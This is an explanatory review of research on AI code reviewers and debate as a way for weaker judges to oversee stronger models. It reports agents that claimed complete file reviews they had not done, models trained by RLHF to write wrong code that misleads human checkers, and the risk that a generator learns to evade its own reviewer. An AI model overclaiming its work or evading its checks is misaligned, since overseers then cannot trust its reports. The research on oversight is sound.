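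Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve SWE-bench issues from ten Python projects. Of these, 101 failed the benchmark's official tests, which the agent couldn't see. The agent had changed no code in 16 of the failed attempts and had broken something that used to work in 9. The other 76 left out a branch, a check or some other behaviour that the issue called for. These omissions made up almost nine tenths of the faulty patches that contained any code.

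### An integer that passes for a Boolean

One of these omissions is in a patch for Django, a framework for building websites in Python. Django's `isnull` filter selects database records according to whether a field is empty. It expects True or False, but it also accepted other values, such as the number 1, and handled them inconsistently. In the discussion under the bug report, Ericson's *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value*, the developers agreed that Django should raise an error for anything that isn't a Boolean. GPT-5.4 added this check, where `self.rhs` is the value the programmer supplied:

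```python
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

The check accepts 1 and 0 because Python treats them as equal to True and False, though the code looks like a direct translation of the request. A Django maintainer had suggested `isinstance(self.rhs, bool)`, which would reject both numbers because it examines the value's type.

The agent also wrote a test for its patch that happened to use the number 1. The test would have failed immediately, but the agent never got it to run and submitted the patch anyway.

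Guo and colleagues had a small reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, vote on this patch. When it was given only the issue and the patch, it voted to accept all five times. When it was also given notes compiled by the researchers' software, including a remark that this kind of check "can be surprising for 0/1", it voted to reject all five times. The remark is a correct critique, but the model also rejected about three quarters of the acceptable patches when given notes of this kind, so it may not have understood the remark.

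The official test may not be a fair measure of this patch. Django introduced the change as a warning and made it an error only in a later version, so a test written for the warning would probably reject a correct patch that raised an error. Other SWE-bench tasks have similar problems. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a Django task whose test requires the exact wording of a warning that the task description never specifies. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), a test rejects a working patch because it formats a list of arguments differently. Some of the 101 rejected attempts may therefore be acceptable, although the Django patch does have the flaw that Guo and colleagues describe.

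### What each kind of evidence adds

A reviewer's *defect catch* is the share of faulty programs it rejects, and its *over-rejection* is the share of acceptable programs it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 100% on both, so a reviewer is useful only if its defect catch is well above its over-rejection.

Reviewers that saw only the patch accepted nearly everything. In a set of 32 Django patches that the researchers used to design their experiments, Llama missed all nine omissions, and GPT-4.1 caught 27% of defects. Reviewers did not do much better when they saw the full record of the agent's work. Qwen-2.5-32B still caught only 17% of omissions.

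The reviewers caught far more defects when they were told what was missing. Guo and colleagues created 15 faulty patches by removing part of the logic from correct ones while leaving code that still ran. Adding a note that named the missing part raised the share of defects caught from 53% to 100% for GPT-4.1 and from 7% to 100% for Llama. However, all 15 patches were faulty and all 15 notes were true, so a reviewer that simply accepted every note would also have scored 100%.

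For real patches, nobody knows in advance what is missing. The researchers' software compiled notes on which requirements a patch seemed to address and what looked risky, but didn't check whether the notes were right. With these notes, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the faulty patches in the design set and 86% of the acceptable ones.

Finally, the researchers gave the reviewers the results of the official tests. For each reviewer, they used the design set to choose the better of two ways of presenting these results, then tested that choice on the other 122 attempts.

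| Reviewer | Defect catch, unchecked notes (%) | Over-rejection, unchecked notes (%) | Defect catch, official results (%) | Over-rejection, official results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 75 | 98 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 69 | 66 | 96 | 9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43 | 44 | 91 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51 | 41 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 19 | 90 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 62 | 100 | 0 |

With unchecked notes, no reviewer's defect catch rate was more than 10 percentage points above its over-rejection rate, and for two reviewers it was lower. Only 32 of these patches were acceptable, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The notes made reviewers more likely to reject patches without clearly helping them tell good patches from bad ones.

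Seeing the official test results improved both measures for five of the six reviewers. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the same tests determined which patches counted as faulty. A reviewer, or a one-line script, could get a perfect score by repeating the results. Guo and colleagues therefore treat these scores as an upper limit. They call a disputed requirement *groundable* if the reviewer has access to an independent check that can settle it, and argue that groundability matters more than how much the reviewer has to read.

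### Why larger reviewers weren't better

When both models had unchecked notes, Qwen3-235B caught far fewer faulty patches than Llama, despite having almost 30 times as many parameters. This is mostly because Qwen3 rejected fewer patches overall, including far fewer acceptable ones. On a separate set of 61 correct patches, Llama wrongly rejected 37, while GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" for 40. If the notes lack the fact needed to judge a patch, a larger model may be more cautious without being able to give a better answer.

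When reviewers had the official test results, their quality depended on whether they read them correctly. Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of the acceptable patches even though the evidence stated that the tests had passed. The researchers repeated the experiment and examined 198 of the model's mistaken rejections. In 173 of them, its reasoning contradicted the evidence it cited. It would quote a line saying the official tests had passed, then conclude that they had failed, apparently because some of the agent's own commands had failed for unrelated reasons. Telling the model to treat the official results as decisive didn't solve the problem.

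Llama made the same mistake in all five votes on a correct PHP patch, probably because the issue described the original bug in detail. Guo and colleagues recommend that software act directly on a clear test result instead of asking a model to interpret it. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the six reviewers also differ in their training.

### Building checks without the official tests

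Someone who asks an agent to resolve a new issue has no official tests for it. Guo and colleagues therefore built a sequence of automatic checks:

1. If the agent changed no code, reject.
2. If the patch introduced an error that software can detect without running the code, such as an undefined name, reject.
3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test from the issue and the patch. Keep it only if it fails on the original code because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the patched code, rejecting the patch if the test fails and accepting it if the test passes.
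4. Send any undecided patch to Llama, which may accept, reject or answer "uncertain".

On 121 of GPT-5.4's attempts, this procedure caught 76% of the defective ones and wrongly rejected 66% of the correct ones. On 59 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 80% and 67%. These results are slightly better than Llama's with unchecked notes, but much worse than those with official tests. The automatic checks decided only 36 of the 121 GPT-5.4 cases. Llama judged the other 85 and made 19 of the 21 false rejections.

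The generated tests were informative mainly when they failed. Of the patches that failed one, 82% were faulty. Passing one was almost no evidence that a patch was correct, because 30% of the patches that passed were acceptable, about the same share as among all patches that changed any code. The 82% and 30% figures for failing and passing patches are imprecise because they come from only about 20 patches.

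One patch passed a generated test but failed the official tests because it lacked other required behaviour. Another generated test checked for something the issue hadn't asked for, and even the project's official fix failed it, so a failed test can be misleading too.

### Flaws in files the critic never reads

In a large repository, a critic may also miss a flaw because it never sees the relevant code. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) compared eight models' comments with human reviewers' comments on 350 proposed changes to open-source projects. Given only the changed lines, the models found 15% to 31% of the issues that the reviewers had raised. They did worse when they were also given the contents of the files, particularly on issues that depend on the surrounding code. Kumar suggests that the extra text diluted the models' attention. The scores don't measure the share of all flaws found,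 since the models may have reported real flaws that the reviewers missed.

Coding agents can choose which files to open, and they often stop early. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models up to five review tasks, three of which involved code. All the files for a task fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and a file counted as read if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it. The agents still left at least one file unread in 68% of runs. In 53% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27% it didn't mention the unread files.

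Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A critique that doesn't mention a file is therefore poor evidence that the file is sound. Unlike most claims about code, a claim to have read every file is easy to check. A supervisor can compare the agent's log of opened files with the full list of files without understanding any of the code.

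Splitting the work into very small changes may not help either. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) reports that bugs survived code review least often in changes to around ten files, and more often in changes to two or three files or to more than 20. This may be because very small changes leave out context a reviewer needs, while very large ones contain too much to inspect carefully.

### Critics that describe a flaw and accept it

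Current models are much better reviewers than Llama-3.1-8B, especially if they can run the code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three of them on 90 Django patches written by coding agents. All 90 patches had passed the benchmark's own tests, but the researchers counted 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, mostly based on a stricter set of tests.

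Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The reviewers could read the whole repository, run commands and write their own tests, but couldn't use the internet. The last column shows how often a reviewer that rejected a wrong patch also identified the defect the researchers had recorded.

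| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (%) | Correct patches rejected (%) | Price per review (US cents) | Rejections naming the defect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67 | 6 | 4.4 | 67 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45 | 6 | 12.0 | 73 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 65 | 6 | 2.3 | 68 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49 | 9 | 4.7 | 79 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78 | 6 | 0.2 | 75 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51 | 11 | 0.8 | 63 |

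Every model caught more wrong patches at high effort than at low. Opus got nearly all of its improvement by medium effort, where it accepted 47% of the wrong patches and each review cost 9.5 cents. Even the best setting let through almost half of the wrong patches. If one patch in six is wrong before review, about 91% of the patches that Opus accepts at high effort are correct, compared with 83% without a reviewer.

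Over all nine settings, the reviewers described the recorded defect in about 52% of their reviews of wrong patches, but only 41% of those reviews ended in rejection. They named the defect in 146 of the 205 reviews that rejected a wrong patch and in 111 of the 290 that accepted one. A judge who read the critiques could therefore have caught more wrong patches than one who saw only "accept" or "reject". Saunders and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their experiments on summaries, where models' ratings reflected flaws that their critiques left out.

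Some of the 55 patches may not have deserved rejection. A later analysis judged that for 32 of them, the failed test may check something the issue doesn't require, and that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only six. With those 32 excluded, high effort was no longer better than low by the study's statistical standard for any of the models. A reviewer that described the tested behaviour but accepted the patch may have correctly decided that the user hadn't asked for that behaviour.

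The study has other weaknesses. The researchers corrected 11 labels after collecting the reviews, but the original labels gave the same main conclusions. Claude models judged what the issues required and whether the critiques named the defects, and nobody checked those judgements. Only the Opus experiment had a plan registered in advance. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that uses a model to review code before developers merge it, and Zhang is also part of the project.

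All the patches came from one well-known repository, and Opus could write many of the official fixes from memory. Remembering a fix apparently didn't help it find flaws. At high effort, it accepted 57% of wrong patches for issues whose fix it could fully reproduce, compared with 31% for other issues. Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may accept a patch because it resembles the fix it remembers, but the two groups of issues may also differ in difficulty.

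### Making the code easier to check

Developers can also write code in a way that exposes more of its flaws. In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) planted 11 flaws in two versions of a 500-line Python program. The stricter version specified exactly what kind of data each function takes and returns, prevented most data from changing after creation, and included the rules for each part of the program next to the code. A reviewer who reads that a function must accept scores in any order, for example, can see that code that works only on sorted scores is wrong.

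The reviewer, a small model called Gemma 4 e4b, examined one function at a time and answered several separate questions about it. In half of the tests, it also received a documentation tool's description of the other parts of the program that the function used.

| Code | Documentation tool | Flaws found | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 6 of 11 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 9 of 11 | 100.0 |
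| Stricter | No | 9 of 11 | 88.9 |
| Stricter | Yes | 10 of 11 | 95.7 |

The two measures together raised recall from 54.5% to 90.9%, but that is only four more flaws, which is very little evidence. If the changes had no real effect and each of those four flaws were equally likely to be gained or lost, all four would still be gained or all four lost about one time in eight. In an earlier experiment with eight flaws and a single question per function, however, the reviewer found five flaws in the ordinary code without the tool and only four in the stricter code with it. Winninger thinks the model stopped after the first suspicious thing it found, and calls the findings preliminary.

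The design also favoured the stricter version because several of the planted flaws broke rules that Winninger had written beside the code. In ordinary projects, a flaw may break a rule that nobody has written down. The slightly lower precision suggests that written rules can also produce false alarms by giving a reviewer more possible violations to report.

### Critiques that someone can run

Asking a model to explain its verdict doesn't make it more accurate if the model can't test the explanation. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five older models to judge, without running the code, whether short programs met their descriptions. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain and fix any fault. The share of faulty programs it accepted fell only from 2.4% to zero. The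 effect was much smaller for some of the other models.

In almost half of the false rejections in the study, the models reported a logic error, often without giving an input that would demonstrate it. In another 14%, they relied on requirements they had invented. Jin and Chen propose running the original program and the critic's suggested fix on the same tests and deciding by the results rather than by how convincing the explanation sounds.

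The Claude reviewers could run code, and 216 of their 232 rejections included a concrete input and its output, or a command and its result. Of their 27 false alarms, only one described a defect that didn't exist, although two others couldn't be verified. These results are much better than those in the study by Jin and Chen, but the models were also newer and the tasks different, so running code may explain only part of the improvement.

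If a critic of the Django patch writes that the new check accepts 1, the judge can run the filter with 1 and see that no error appears. The judge doesn't need to know how Python compares numbers with Booleans, and if the critic had hallucinated the bug, the same run would show that too. If the critic writes only that the check "may not cover every non-Boolean value", the critique is still true, but to confirm it the judge has to find such a value, which is most of the critic's work.

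Concrete critiques are therefore the most useful kind for supervision, especially for omissions, because they give the judge an input and an expected result to check. A training method can also reward them automatically, as *ExecCritic* does with tests.

But running the code doesn't settle what the user wanted. In 18 of the 27 false alarms, the Claude reviewers had found real defects that Django's official fix shares. The judge would have to work out what the issue requires to decide whether those defects justify rejecting the patch.

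## Can a weaker judge rely on a stronger model's critique?

When a generator is more capable than its judge, the judge has to evaluate code they couldn't have written, often using a critique they couldn't have written either. The critique can help only if the judge uses it, but a judge who accepts every claim in it is letting the critic make the decision.

Researchers usually study this problem by replacing the human judge with a weaker model, on tasks whose correct answers are known but hidden from the judge. The model is cheaper than human judges, and the known answers make its mistakes easy to count, but it may not fail in the same ways as a person.

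### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A generator wrote a solution, and a copy of the same model acted as the critic and agreed or disagreed with it. The two exchanged arguments over two rounds, and then a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but couldn't run code. The critic won if its position was correct, so it had no reason to object to a solution it thought was right.

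The main comparison was with *consultancy*, in which the generator defends its solution and there is no critic. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions. If three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 75% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 43%.

The last two columns below give wrong solutions that the judge accepted, as a share of all solutions.

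| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Solved alone by generator / judge (%) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Wrongly accepted, no critic (%) | Wrongly accepted, with critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 | 18.3 | 8.3 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 | 27.7 | 18.5 |
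| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 | 13.3 | 14.9 |

The critic helped in three pairings, mostly by getting the judge to reject more wrong solutions. In the larger Qwen pairing, about 26% of the solutions were wrong. With the critic, the share of these that the judge rejected rose from roughly 39% to 67%, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed at about 5%. Catching more wrong solutions is the more useful improvement for training, because accepting a wrong program rewards the generator for writing it.

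The changes in the last two rows weren't statistically significant, although the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points. Only one of the three code pairings improved, so the evidence for code is weaker than the overall count of three out of five suggests.

### When did the critic help?

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions. The critic must tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge does when shown only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of simply accepting them.

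A generation-verification gap in the stronger model isn't enough to ensure that its critiques help a weaker judge. All the stronger models had this gap. They solved 60% to 74% of the tasks but scored 76% to 91% when they judged solutions. But in the two pairings that didn't improve, the judge was already about as accurate as the critic, so the critic had little to add.

The researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the three successful pairings, the judges had done so in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge's rate was 82% under consultancy but only 31% after a debate, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 67% to 53%. With a critic present, these two judges tended to summarise the arguments without testing them. No person has checked Claude's labels, but a few mislabelled transcripts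 could not explain a drop as large as the one for gpt-oss.

In one success, the task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. (A node's subtree is the node and everything below it.) The program rejected any s smaller than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the higher minimum, the judge made up its own test with n = 3 and s = 3. The program built a tree whose subtree sizes add up to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 instead of reporting that no valid tree exists.

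The gpt-oss judge failed on a much shorter program:

```python
m = 1
while m < n: m <<= 1   # double m
print(4 * m)
```

For n = 0, the correct answer is 1, but the program prints 4 because its loop never runs. The critic named this input, although it wrongly predicted that the program would print 0. The judge replied that the program has a special case for zero, which it doesn't, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Running the program once on the critic's input would have shown that it was wrong.

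Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The critic's advantage alone might explain the results. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic was wrong about 10.7% of the solutions, and the judge was wrong about 12.1% after a full debate. A supervisor who followed the critic's verdicts would have done slightly better than one who followed the judge's.

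Checking is still useful, because a supervisor usually can't tell in advance how often a critic is wrong. Critics objected to correct solutions in 3% to 11% of the code problems. In one case, a critic skipped a line while tracing a correct program, reported the wrong output, and repeated the mistake after the generator pointed it out. The experiment shows that a judge can gain most of a good critic's accuracy, but it is much weaker evidence that a judge can recognise a bad critic.

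Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring both models on a small labelled sample before relying on a critic. They regard their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. In a later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal add mathematics problems and say that the judge must be above a certain level of capability. That level can't be measured simply by the share of tasks the judge solves alone. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight and used critiques well, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its problems and didn't, though the tasks were too different for a strict comparison.

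### One critique was enough

The judges hardly benefited from the argument that followed the first critique. In the successful pairings, they gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 was 84.6% with one critique and 83.3% with a debate. Excluding the original solution, a single critique and verdict cost about 2 cents per problem, while a debate cost 6 cents.

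When the researchers added a second generator that defended its own solution, the larger Qwen judge did not clearly improve and the smaller one got worse, so the benefit didn't come just from giving the judge more to read.

How much the critic helped also depended on the judge and its instructions. The researchers originally prompted the judge to distrust the generator's defence and construct its own check. As a result, it sometimes reported nonexistent bugs, even when the generator and critic had correctly agreed that the program worked. The researchers then tried a simpler prompt and a stronger judge on the same debates.

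| Judge | Prompt | Macro-F1 without a critic (%) | Macro-F1 with a critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 |

With a critic, every version scored about 84%. Much of the 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse when it worked alone, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable figure. With the simpler prompt, the stronger judge's gain wasn't statistically significant. But the simpler prompt isn't better for every model. It lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge more often formatted its verdict incorrectly.

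### Why earlier results disagreed

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results, with debate doing worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. They later attributed some of the negative results to errors in BigCodeBench, where debate had led judges to accept far more programs labelled wrong. An automated review found problems in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January that means ten entries, but the test required nine, so a judge that accepted a program producing ten was marked wrong.

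*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat consultancy on all nine of its tasks, which ranged from reading comprehension to mathematics and logic. But the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than having the judge answer alone. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate than without one. Extra rounds didn't help, as Elasky and colleagues also found.

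Kenton and colleagues also had judges reason step by step before giving a verdict. This either made no difference to their accuracy or lowered it, perhaps because the judges relied on their own reasoning over better arguments from the debaters. This is a problem for the advice that judges should always check the critique, because a judge that checks badly can reason its way to rejecting a correct critique, as the gpt-oss judge did.

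The clearest gains come from experiments in which the judge lacks information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. With a debate, accuracy rose from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for model judges. A person reviewing a patch to a large project is in a similar position if they haven't read most of the files. A critique that quotes the relevant code may therefore help them more than it would on a short contest problem, though none of these experiments tested that.

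### How much does a wider gap matter?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight weakens as the gap in capability grows. They measured capability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

P(weaker player wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

When two players' ratings differ by 400 points, the weaker player wins about one time in eleven. The researchers took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and calculated separate ratings for debating and for judging debates.

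On the main set of questions, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges. This is encouraging because it suggests that improving the judge helps. But for a judge 400 points below the debaters, the estimated success rate was only 51.7%, even allowing for intermediate models that each check a somewhat stronger one. Guessing would give 50%.

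The 51.7% is a projection from fitted lines, and the questions didn't involve code. The debaters had to defend assigned sides, and the judge couldn't run tests. The figure is therefore a poor forecast for a judge who can run a program on an input the critic supplies. The general trend is still a reason for caution about Elasky and colleagues' results, since most of their judges were only a step or two below the generator.

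Across these studies, critiques seem to help judges of intermediate strength most. Gemma 7B and Qwen3-4B were probably too weak to use them, while Qwen3.5-122B was nearly as accurate without a critic. As generators improve, human judges will get closer to being too weak to use critiques, unless critiques also become easier to check.

### Could training make wrong code more convincing?

A generator trained on people's approval may learn to write code that looks correct instead of code that is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using a 7-billion-parameter code model and ten students experienced in Python. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

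There weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers instead rewarded the code model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this substitute because a pilot study had found that people typically wrote two or three simple tests. The reward matched the students' judgements almost as well as those judgements matched each other.

Training raised the students' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but hardly changed the share of programs that were correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

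The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the students found them harder to read and relied more on testing. They also contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training set-up produced much of the effect. In the programming experiment, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. When they corrected similar faults in one of the question-answering experiments, training made the model more accurate instead of more misleading. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, and they doubt that the faults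 explain most of its result. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but a reward based on two simple tests could plausibly produce it.

A critic can help by finding inputs that a hurried person wouldn't try. Elasky and colleagues' puzzle results offer some support for this. Opus 4.5 wrongly accepted 16.0% of all solutions when it saw only the solution, and 27.7% when it also read the generator's defence. Adding a critic to the debate lowered this to 18.5%, so a critic can undo most of the effect of a persuasive but mistaken explanation.

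But those generators hadn't trained against a judge with a critic. A generator that did would earn rewards for faults that both the judge and the critic miss, so the problem could return and be harder to notice. Better tests are more dependable where they exist. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing all the tests, it became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

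### What if the critic has the same blind spots?

A critic that misunderstands a problem in the same way as the generator will approve the wrong program. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

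where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Goel and colleagues' full version also counts which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

Suppose a generator and a critic each get 10% of problems wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of problems, and the critic misses only 10% of the generator's mistakes. If they agree on 91% of problems, κ is 0.5, and the critic misses 55% of the generator's mistakes. The critic's accuracy is 90% in both cases, so a developer who looks only at accuracy won't notice the difference.

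Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct more often than answers from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate. They also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, so the size of the problem for code is unknown.

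The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were copies of the generators, which should make shared blind spots as likely as possible. They approved about 22% to 53% of the wrong solutions, depending on the pairing. In most of the missed cases that Claude reviewed, the critic had accepted the generator's interpretation of the problem and checked the solution against it. But the critics also caught many mistakes, so a copy of the generator can still be a useful critic. A critic from another developer might have caught more, but the researchers didn't test one.

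Goel and colleagues' trend suggests that a critic from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the generator, so developers would have to measure the overlap on code like their own. Running the code on an input that the critic names gives evidence that doesn't depend on either model's reasoning, but someone still has to know what the output should be. If both models take "inclusive" to mean nine days when the user meant ten, the generator will write the wrong program and the critic will write a test that it passes.

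### What would show that critiques are keeping pace?

The most direct test would keep the judge the same while the generator and critic improve. Suppose the share of defects an unaided judge catches falls from 60% to 40% over several generations of models. Critiques are keeping pace if the same judge stays near 70% with them and doesn't reject correct code more often, but not if its catch rate falls along with the unaided rate. Kenton and colleagues ran a small version of this test and found that stronger debaters made a fixed judge slightly more accurate, though they tested only single opening arguments and the effect was weak on tasks where the judge had all the information.

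A test of whether a weaker judge can rely on a stronger model's critique should use faults from the newest generator, because planted bugs or older models' mistakes may be easier to find. The labels must also come from something other than the critic, such as extensive hidden tests or failures that users report later. This matters especially for model-written code, where the recall of OpenAI's reviewer fell faster than on human-written code as its token budget shrank.

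A judge can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides data for checking this, including 1,266 usable arguments about whether particular Python programs are correct. Some of these arguments rightly call a program faulty but misidentify the fault. A judge who accepts one is marked correct in an ordinary test, but has learned to trust an argument that could just as easily have been made against a correct program. Tests of critics should therefore record whether the judge can identify the real fault, and should include some false critiques to see whether the judge rejects them.

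Researchers could get even stronger evidence by training a generator on verdicts from a judge who uses critiques, then comparing how often the judge approves its code with how well the code scores on hidden tests. If both rise, the critiques are probably improving the code, but if only approval rises, the generator is learning to get past the critic. Elasky and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the verdicts. Accurate verdicts are necessary for this training to work, but they don't show that it would.

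Finally, some of the judges need to be people. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a function would produce, while models argued for each answer. The researchers dropped the project in that form, mainly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue well enough for wrong answers to easy questions. Current models may well be able to do this, which would make the experiment worth repeating.

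## What happens when critiques are used in everyday code review?

In everyday code review, nobody has a list of a program's real flaws to check a critique against. Companies and researchers instead measure whether people respond to a comment by editing the code, applying a suggested fix or marking the discussion as closed. Their results differ widely, partly because they count different responses.

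OpenAI runs its automated reviewer on every change to its own code. By October 2025, the system was also handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Trębacz and colleagues found that a general model raised many false alarms when it saw only the changed lines. It raised fewer, and caught more serious issues, when it could read the whole project and run code. Training it for review improved it further.

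### When is a comment worth posting?

Under OpenAI's posting rule, what a comment can be expected to save must exceed the cost of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. The chance that the comment is right must therefore be greater than

(V + H) / (S + H)

where S is the cost saved by a correct comment, V is the cost of checking it and H is the additional harm of a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct comment saves 120 minutes, checking takes 10 and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth posting if it has more than a 15% chance of being right. But if false alarms also teach programmers to ignore later comments, the harm might be closer to 60 minutes, and the threshold rises to 39%. A comment about a typo in a private notebook may save nothing, so it isn't worth posting even if it is certainly correct.

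It is hard to measure how often the comments are right. In a talk about the system, Trębacz describes several occasions when a comment on old code seemed wrong until an hour's investigation showed it was right. A programmer who gave up after ten minutes would have counted it as a false alarm. OpenAI also hired experienced engineers to rate comments, but they found it hard to judge code they didn't maintain. The team therefore pays close attention to what code authors do.

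The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led to an edit, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. The gap might mean that the reviewer is wrong more often about model-written code, or that people put less effort into improving code they didn't write. The figures also don't show how many flaws the reviewer missed in the 64% of changes it didn't comment on.

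### Why training needs a different critic

OpenAI trains its reviewer separately from the automated graders that score code during training. A grader can use extra information about the task to check precisely whether the code follows the instructions. A reviewer often has to guess the author's intent from an incomplete description and the project's conventions.

False alarms also do less harm in training than in code review, because they don't waste a programmer's time. GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average, so a false alarm that lowers every score in the group by the same amount makes no difference, but a consistent bias against some attempts does. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code that scores well with an over-sensitive grader but frustrates users.

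Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model, so training them separately doesn't make the reviewer independent. Trębacz says this creates a risk that the generator will avoid its own checks by default. To watch for this, the team compares how often the reviewer finds issues worth fixing in model-written and human-written changes. This test is weak because the generator would receive fewer comments whether it had learned to write better code or to hide its bugs.

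### How often do programmers accept the comments?

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside OpenAI, examined 54,713 comments by three coding agents on 341 popular Python projects. The discussion was marked as resolved for 73% of comments by GitHub's Copilot, 67% by Cursor and 55% by Codex. Comments that included replacement code were the most likely to be resolved, and long comments were less likely to be.

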